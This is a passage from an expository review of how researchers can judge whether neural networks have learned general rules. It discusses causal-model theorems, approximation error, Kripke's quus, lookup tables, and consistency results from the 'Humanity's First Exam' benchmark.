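Decisions can reveal causes. Suppose we want to learn how smoking affects a disease by watching only a doctor's decisions about whether to flag patients as high-risk. The doctor scores 1 for flagging a patient who has the disease, −1 for flagging one who doesn't, and 0 for not flagging. The best policy is to flag whenever the probability of disease is above 50%.

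- One set of shifts makes a patient smoke with probability p and otherwise removes the disease. The doctor starts flagging when p passes 0.625. The probability of disease at that point must be 50%, so among people made to smoke it is 0.5/0.625, or 80%.
- Another set stops a patient from smoking with probability p and otherwise causes the disease. The doctor stops flagging when p passes 0.625. If q is the probability of disease among people made not to smoke, then 0.625q + 0.375 = 0.5, so q is 20%.

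We can therefore infer from the doctor's decisions that smoking raises the risk from 20% to 80%. If the doctor's regret can be as high as 0.1, the doctor may decide wrongly whenever the probability of disease is between 45% and 55%. The first switch could then come anywhere between p = 0.56 and p = 0.69, so we could conclude only that the risk for smokers is between 73% and 89%.

The proof relies on several assumptions:

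- The agent's decision affects its score directly, and not by changing the environment. Classification fits this description, but steering a robot does not.
- The best decision depends on the environment, so that at least one shift calls for a different decision.
- The variables include all common causes and have finitely many values, though the agent need not observe them all.
- Whoever reconstructs the causal model knows how the agent's decisions are scored.
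- The environment is not one of a few finely tuned exceptions, such as one where a variable changes how much the score varies but never its average.

The agent may also know which shift has occurred. This makes its task easier, so it needs at least the same knowledge when the shift is unannounced. Richens and Everitt expect that the first assumption could be relaxed. *General agents contain world models* (2025) and *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) continue this line of work.

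The theorem gives the structure account only limited support, because it requires low regret under every mixture of interventions on every variable, whereas the experiments in earlier sections each tested a few shifts. Richens and Everitt expect that robustness to fewer shifts implies only partial causal knowledge. Their theorem also does not cover changes in the task, such as the new classes Chou and colleagues used.

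The agent has "learned" a causal model only in the sense that someone could reconstruct the model from the agent's decisions. An enormous table listing the best decision for every shift would also count as having learned one. The theorem therefore shows what information a robust agent must have, but not how the agent stores or uses it.

The theorem is also relevant to the coverage account, because a model has to get that information from somewhere. Richens and Everitt consider a classifier that must adapt to changes in both its input features and its labels. To adapt, it needs information about whether the labels cause the features or the features cause the labels. Even unlimited data from a single source is generally not enough to determine this without further assumptions, so the classifier would need data from other environments or a designer who builds the answer in.

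### Exact mechanisms and good approximations

*Exactness at Inference* makes the stronger claim that a model generalises outside its training distribution only if it uses a representation whose parts and operations correspond, for every permitted input, to those of the process that generated the data. For x², a program that multiplies x by itself meets this condition, apart from rounding, but a network that approximates the curve with short straight lines does not, however small its error.

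The paper presents this as a criterion that fits the known successes and failures, not as a theorem. It says the criterion would be refuted if a fitted approximation matched a curved function exactly on shifts chosen to make the approximation fail. High accuracy would not be enough, which makes the criterion hard to refute but also limits its practical importance. If generalising means being exactly right everywhere, it is unsurprising that approximations do not generalise.

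Many uses require only a small error over a limited range. Suppose a network approximates x² between 0 and 10 with straight pieces of width h that meet on the curve. The largest error is h²/4, so 100 pieces of width 0.1 give an error of at most 0.0025. Moving the pieces slightly would halve this to 0.00125, the smallest possible for 100 pieces. The trained networks in the paper had errors 1.3 to 14.9 times the smallest possible for their number of pieces, which would still be below 0.02 here. It would be fair to say that such a network squares numbers between 0 and 10 to within 0.02, but not that it has learned to square numbers in general, since it goes wrong beyond 10.

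A small error may become unacceptable when a system performs many steps. If step k adds an error of up to εₖ, and each later step j multiplies any error it receives by at most Lⱼ, the total error after n steps is at most

Σₖ εₖ × (the product of Lⱼ over all later steps j)

If each of 20 steps adds an error of at most 0.0001 and leaves earlier errors unchanged, the total error cannot exceed 0.002. If each step can also double the error it receives, the total could reach about 105. An exact step adds no error, so exact mechanisms have an advantage in long calculations.

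A model can also be exact in one respect and approximate in another. In one of the paper's experiments, the correct answer depended only on a point's distance from the centre. Some networks computed this distance exactly but had to learn how the answer depended on it. Their error was about 0.05 at both familiar and new angles, but at new distances it rose to 4.88, twice that of ordinary networks.

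### Addition and quus

Even perfect answers on every training example do not determine which rule a model has learned. The philosopher Saul Kripke illustrated the problem in 1982 with an invented operation called quus:

x quus y = x + y if both numbers are below 57, and 5 otherwise

Addition and quus both give 52 for 40 and 12, but for 68 and 57, addition gives 125 and quus gives 5. If no number in the training data reaches 57, both rules fit the data equally well. Testing larger numbers can rule out this version of quus, but another version might differ from addition only above a million. For any finite set of examples, some other rule fits them all and gives different answers elsewhere.

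Kripke asked what makes it true that a person means addition and not quus. Looking inside a calculator would not completely answer the same question about a machine, because a real calculator has limited memory and can break down, and nothing in its wiring marks some of its outputs as mistakes. Researchers can avoid this difficulty by stating the rule they are testing for. They then only need to find out whether the model's answers match it, and over what range.

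When the training data fit more than one rule, something else must favour the rule a network learns, such as the network's design or its training method. Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, describe recurrent networks trained on sentences that fit two rules for forming questions. The networks learned a rule based on word order. In a later study with the same data, a different training objective led language models to learn the grammatical rule.

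Which inputs count as covered by the training data also depends on the rules being considered. *Exactness at Inference* trained models on sin(x² + y²) at distances of 1 to 2.2 from the centre and tested them at distances up to 4. Because the sine function repeats, the training data already contained the answers to 56.3% of the distant test points. A group of six neural networks did about equally badly on these points and the rest. A search through possible formulas found the right one when sine was among the operations it could use, but returned a wrong one without it.

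### Inputs on which rival rules disagree

No finite test can exclude every possible rule, but a well-chosen input can exclude many at once. A correct answer to 1,000 + 1,000 rules out every version of quus with a threshold of 1,000 or less, but a million correct answers with numbers below 57 would not rule out any version with a threshold of 57 or more. The bracket strings with equal counts but improper nesting were informative for the same reason.

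Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) used this approach in *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* to test whether language models merely reproduce familiar word patterns. They described invented languages to the models without giving examples, and chose rules for which familiar patterns often led to wrong answers. For every rule, at least one model clearly followed the instructions, and some translations matched the answer key exactly. This is evidence that the models use more than surface patterns, but it does not identify the mechanism. Zimmerman and colleagues claim only that some abstraction occurs, not that it is reliable.

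If a model gets 1,000 randomly chosen inputs right, we can be 95% confident that its error rate on inputs drawn in the same way is below about 0.3%. But a random test can completely miss a rare kind of input, as happened with the network that could not count much past forty.

### When a lookup table can pass

A lookup table stores answers instead of computing them. For addition modulo 113, a table with 12,769 entries would always be right, so testing its answers could not distinguish it from a network that adds angles. If the domain is unlimited, however, no finite table can cover every input, and a researcher can expose the table by testing an input longer than any it contains.

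A finite domain can also be too large to store in a table. There are 10²⁰ pairs of numbers with up to ten digits. A table with a trillion entries would cover only one pair in 100 million, so a test of even a few random pairs would almost certainly include one missing from the table.

If a trained network might be using a lookup table, we also have to ask where the table's entries would come from. Nanda and colleagues' network memorised its training pairs early on, but only later answered the other 70% correctly. A table of training examples would not contain those answers, so this later success ruled one out, even though the domain was small. Researchers can rarely make this argument about large language models, because they seldom know everything in the training data.

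A table that contains every correct answer for the stated domain counts as a general rule by the definition used here. Whether a model uses a table or an algorithm matters when someone wants to extend the domain or change the task. An algorithm might be adapted to a new modulus by changing one number, whereas a table would need new answers throughout.

### What each kind of evidence can show

Testing a model's answers does not establish how it works, and even a mechanism found by studying its internals may not operate on new inputs.

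| Evidence | Can show | Cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs on which rules disagree | A particular rival rule is wrong | No other rival fits |
| Consistency across variants | Success does not depend on one wording or a lucky attempt | The model follows the intended rule |
| Measured invariance | A representation stays the same under a chosen change | The model uses that representation |
| Intervention | A component affects the answers on the tested inputs | It has the same role on other inputs |
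| Prediction made in advance | A measurement contains information about future behaviour | The measured property causes that behaviour |

Consistency alone can mislead because a model can follow a wrong rule perfectly consistently. For example, the bracket networks that followed the equal-count rule accepted every OOD string. Measured invariance can also mislead. CLIP's doodle embeddings overlapped with those of other images, but the model still failed on doodles of unseen classes.

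An intervention shows what causes a model's behaviour only on the inputs where researchers perform it. For example, some attention heads in the bracket networks changed roles on unfamiliar strings. Lee and colleagues cite a similar problem with a feature that researchers had found in chat-formatted text and linked to refusing requests. The feature did not carry over when the model processed ordinary web text.

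Lee and colleagues argue that claims about a model's internals should be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. For example, the claim that a network adds by combining angles is falsifiable if researchers specify which answers should change when they alter an angle. It is reproducible if repeated experiments give the same result, and predictive if researchers can use it to correctly predict failures that nobody has yet observed. Each requirement addresses a different weakness in the table, so a claim that meets all three has much better support than one that rests on a single kind of evidence.

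### Consistency in Humanity's First Exam

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) shows how demanding consistency can be. The benchmark tested 18 current models on 544 prompts for tasks such as counting objects in a picture or rearranging letters. The prompts form 136 families of four. The four prompts in a family test the same skill, with small changes in names, wording or layout. Each model answered every prompt six times.

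The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. To measure consistency, Kelly and colleagues estimated how often a model would answer all four prompts in a family correctly four times each. If it gives c correct answers in six tries at one prompt, the chance that four tries chosen from those six are all correct is

C(c, 4) / C(6, 4)

where C(n, 4) is the number of ways to choose four items from n. Five correct answers out of six give 5/15, or one third. The family's score is the product of the results for its four prompts. By this measure, the average for the five best models was 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%.

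Part of the drop occurs because a model has more chances to make a mistake over 16 tries. If OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had an independent 97.8% chance of being right on each try, it would get all 16 right only 70% of the time. It scored 92.4%, so its errors must be concentrated on a few prompts that it repeatedly gets wrong. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall came from prompts they failed on every try, and half from prompts they sometimes got right.

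A model that sometimes solves a prompt has the ability but does not use it reliably, whereas if it always solves three prompts in a family and always fails the fourth, it may have a rule that does not cover the whole family. Among the 12 best models, most families with any errors had them on only one prompt. Different models also tended to fail on the same prompt. In one spatial-reasoning family, 15 of the 18 models did so.

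Many failures may have little to do with rules. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers, and a model that counts perfectly will still give the wrong total if it misses a partly hidden object. Another 8% were closer to shortcut learning, because models overlooked the detail that mattered and answered the familiar version of a puzzle or accepted a false premise.

Results also depended on how long a model could reason. On mathematical and algorithmic families, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 97.5% for consistency at high reasoning effort and 55.1% at low effort. On vision families, the scores were 69.9% and 66.8%. A claim about what such a model can do should therefore specify the reasoning effort.

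Kelly and colleagues kept only prompts that had made at least one of several earlier models fail, so the exam does not measure reliability on everyday questions. They also did not measure human consistency. People answered 90.8% of the original prompts correctly on a single try. If their errors were independent, a typical person would give 16 correct answers in a row only 21% of the time. Human errors are probably not independent, but people might also score well below 100% by this standard.

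### A rule with memorised exceptions

Some answers that a rule would count as wrong are deliberate exceptions to it. English speakers add "-ed" to most verbs to form the past tense, but they remember that "go" becomes "went". In *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks*, Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026) study when one network can both learn a rule and memorise exceptions.

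In their model, each input x is a list of d random numbers. With probability 1 − ε, its label follows the rule

y = sign(w · x)

where w is a fixed list of weights that the learner does not know. With probability ε, the label is a random +1 or −1, which the learner can only memorise. The learner does not know which labels are random. Farné and colleagues measure its error on new inputs that follow the rule, and its error in recalling the random labels.

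A simple linear classifier cannot do well on both. If it learned w perfectly, it would get half the random labels wrong. A kernel machine can do better if it uses a suitable measure of similarity between inputs, such as

K(ρ) = aρ + bρ²

Here ρ is 1 when an input is compared with itself and close to 0 for two unrelated inputs. If each input has 10,000 numbers, ρ is typically about 0.01 for unrelated inputs, so the term bρ² is about 0.0001b. When a training example appears again, its bρ² term is b. The machine can therefore use bρ² to store an exception with little effect on new inputs, and use aρ to learn the rule.

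For one standard training method, kernel ridge regression, the best balance is

b/a = π / (2(1 − ε)²) − 1

This gives 0.94 when 10% of the labels are random and 1.45 when 20% are, so more exceptions require a larger share for memory. At the best balance, the machine fits every random label and learns the rule as well as this training method allows. If b is smaller, learning the rule this well requires a penalty on large weights, and the machine then fails to fit some exceptions. A larger b still lets it fit them all, but it learns the rule less well.

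A model can learn a rule as well as possible and still make errors. With 10% random labels and about 2.2 training examples for each of the d input numbers, the best machine of this kind misclassified 20.8% of new inputs, and no learner could have got below 20.1%. With plenty of data, quadrupling the number of examples halves the machine's error, whereas an ideal learner's error would fall to a quarter.

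Farné and colleagues also tested the idea on photographs. They trained convolutional networks on correctly labelled cats and dogs and 1,228 randomly labelled automobiles, then froze all but the output layer and retrained it with penalties of different strengths. With a four-layer network, the output layer that best distinguished new cats from dogs also gave every automobile the label it had in training. With a two-layer network, the best output layer got some of the automobile labels wrong.

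The experiment does not show that depth alone made the difference, because the exceptions were all automobiles. Automobiles look quite unlike cats and dogs, so they may have been easier to store separately than one unusual cat would be.

An isolated exception does not prove that a network lacks the rule. But neither researchers nor the network can tell from the training data whether the exception is a fact worth remembering or a wrong label to ignore. Researchers can distinguish the two only by choosing a standard.

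### Stating the domain and the tolerance

A claim that a model has learned a general rule is justified if it includes the domain where the rule applies and the error allowed. Some of the results above support only limited claims.

| Broad claim | Claim the evidence supports |
|---|---|
| The network adds modulo 113 | It correctly adds nearly all pairs of the numbers 0 to 112, each of which appeared in training |
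| The network can repeat any item any number of times | It can learn rules for two to eight repetitions, less reliably for the higher numbers |
| The network can count | It correctly predicts the end of a string with up to 38 a's |
| GPT-6.2 Astra can do the tasks in Humanity's First Exam | At its highest tested reasoning effort, its score for getting all 16 tries in a family right is 92.4% |

Researchers should choose the domain and tolerance before testing. Otherwise they could defend almost any claim by excluding the inputs on which the model failed. Someone who discovered that a calculator computes quus could still correctly say that it adds perfectly below 57, but this would not support a prediction about larger numbers.

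Evidence about a model's mechanism can justify claiming that it follows a rule on inputs beyond those tested. If researchers found an exact counter inside a network and showed that it controlled the output, they would have reason to expect correct answers for longer strings, up to the length at which the counter runs out of precision. They could then check this prediction on a string close to that limit.
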